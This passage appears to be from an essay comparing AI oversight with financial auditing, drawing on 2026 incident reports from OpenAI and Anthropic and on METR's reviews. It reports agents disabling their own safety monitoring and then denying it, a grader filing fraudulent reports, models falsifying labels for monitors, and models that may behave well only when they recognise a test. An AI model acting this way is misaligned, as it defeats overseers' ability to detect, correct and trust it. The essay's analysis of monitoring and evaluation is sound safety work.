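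*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October took place in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. Some of the delay may therefore have occurred because traffic was not monitored, rather than because the monitors failed to detect the incidents.

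Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases, so concealment does not explain the delays in detecting them. The case from January went unnoticed for seven months. In two of OpenAI's cases, the model had written in its reasoning that it was unsure whether its actions were ethical or permitted. The companies already had the evidence, as WorldCom's auditors did in 2001.

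Searching transcripts for rare incidents is a base-rate problem, because even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 920 false alarms to check.

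In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), so simply asking the agents what they had done would not have been reliable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's disclosed incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These cases suggest that an overseer doesn't need a theory about a secret long-term goal. It can treat the task as the motive, much as an auditor treats a profit target, and look hardest at assignments that an agent can't complete within the rules.

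### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that relies on internal searches is judging itself, so Anthropic has also asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine its conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

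The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and only to a lesser degree because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reasoning would be weaker for more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

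The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from the company's report, whereas for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, Anthropic had also supplied other materials. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

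In its work the next month, METR had much more access but could publish much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

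Financial auditors also see confidential records, and readers accept their opinions without seeing the ledger because published standards specify what an auditor must check. AI evaluators have no equivalent standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Redaction is therefore a more serious problem in AI evaluation, because outsiders can neither rely on the method's reputation nor check the evidence.

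Other outside investigators have had less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not question the main model involved. An auditor in that position depends on the company for evidence, much as Arthur Andersen depended on WorldCom, which refused to show the firm its ledger.

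If an auditor sees only a model's answers, a company could also mislead the auditor by reporting the answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to their internal layers was decisive for catching the substitution. The same may not hold for large language models, but the result supports evaluators who ask for more than chat access.

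### Targets that may recognise the test

Auditors can rerun a model as often as they like, and fresh copies have no memory of the previous audit. Neither advantage helps much if the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

The AISI incident shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it cannot decide between them. Evidence from the models' activations might do so if it showed whether the models represented the situation as real.

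Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to real systems. An overseer therefore cannot assume that models behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Treutlein and colleagues list test recognition among the things their experiment left out, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Fraud investigators deal with the equivalent problem through surprise stock counts, because a real warehouse looks the same on the day of the count as on any other day. Auditors of language models mostly have to invent the situations they test, which may give the model signs that it is being tested.

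### Blind spots that overseer and overseen may share

A fraud examiner and a dishonest manager are different people with different interests, even if they had similar training. When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the reviewer and the model under review may have learned from much of the same data and overlook the same things. The scan of 481 million transcripts is therefore reassuring only about the kinds of misconduct that Claude can recognise. Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's review of the company's own assessment, which would be a poor substitute for METR's review if it made mistakes similar to those in the assessment.

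The size of the problem depends on how strongly errors go together. If two overseers each miss a share *m* of cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second overseer adds nothing.

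AuditBench's figures allow a rough estimate of how often two runs of the same agent would both miss a behaviour. With chat alone, the agent missed one behaviour, protecting animals, in 4 of 64 runs and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in 47 of 64, or 40% of the time on average. If misses were unrelated, two runs would both fail 16% of the time. But when one run misses a behaviour, the other is more likely to miss it too, so the estimate is (0.06² + 0.73²)/2, or about 27%.

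Agents with Petri's reports missed one behaviour in 27 of 64 runs and the other in 23 of 64, an average of 39%. Neither kind of agent is much better than the other alone, but if one of each kind investigated, both would fail only about 15% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours because the tools differed on them, so the gain would usually be smaller. Still, both kinds of agent ran on the same language model, which suggests that a second auditor with different evidence can help even when it is a copy of the first.

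No published study appears to measure the more worrying case, in which an auditor misses a fault because it shares training with the target. Researchers could measure this by having models from several developers audit the same targets, including targets from the auditors' own model families, and counting how often each auditor misses each target's faults. They would need to compare auditors of similar ability, since a weak auditor from another company might miss more faults for reasons unrelated to shared training.

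Shared blind spots do extra damage when the overseer also grades the model's training. In one of OpenAI's cases, the automated grader marked some of the responses that involved misconduct as correct and others as incorrect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explains that a scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time. Training then steers the model towards misconduct that its grader can't detect, whereas an auditor who overlooks a false invoice doesn't also reward the manager for it.

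The overseer may also be unreliable. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies from Anthropic, describes frontier models that falsified labels for AI monitoring. Neither case shows that models protect one another, since a grader may cut corners for the same reasons as any other agent. But a developer who uses one model to watch another has to audit the overseer, preferably by planting known misconduct in the material it reviews and checking whether the overseer reports it.
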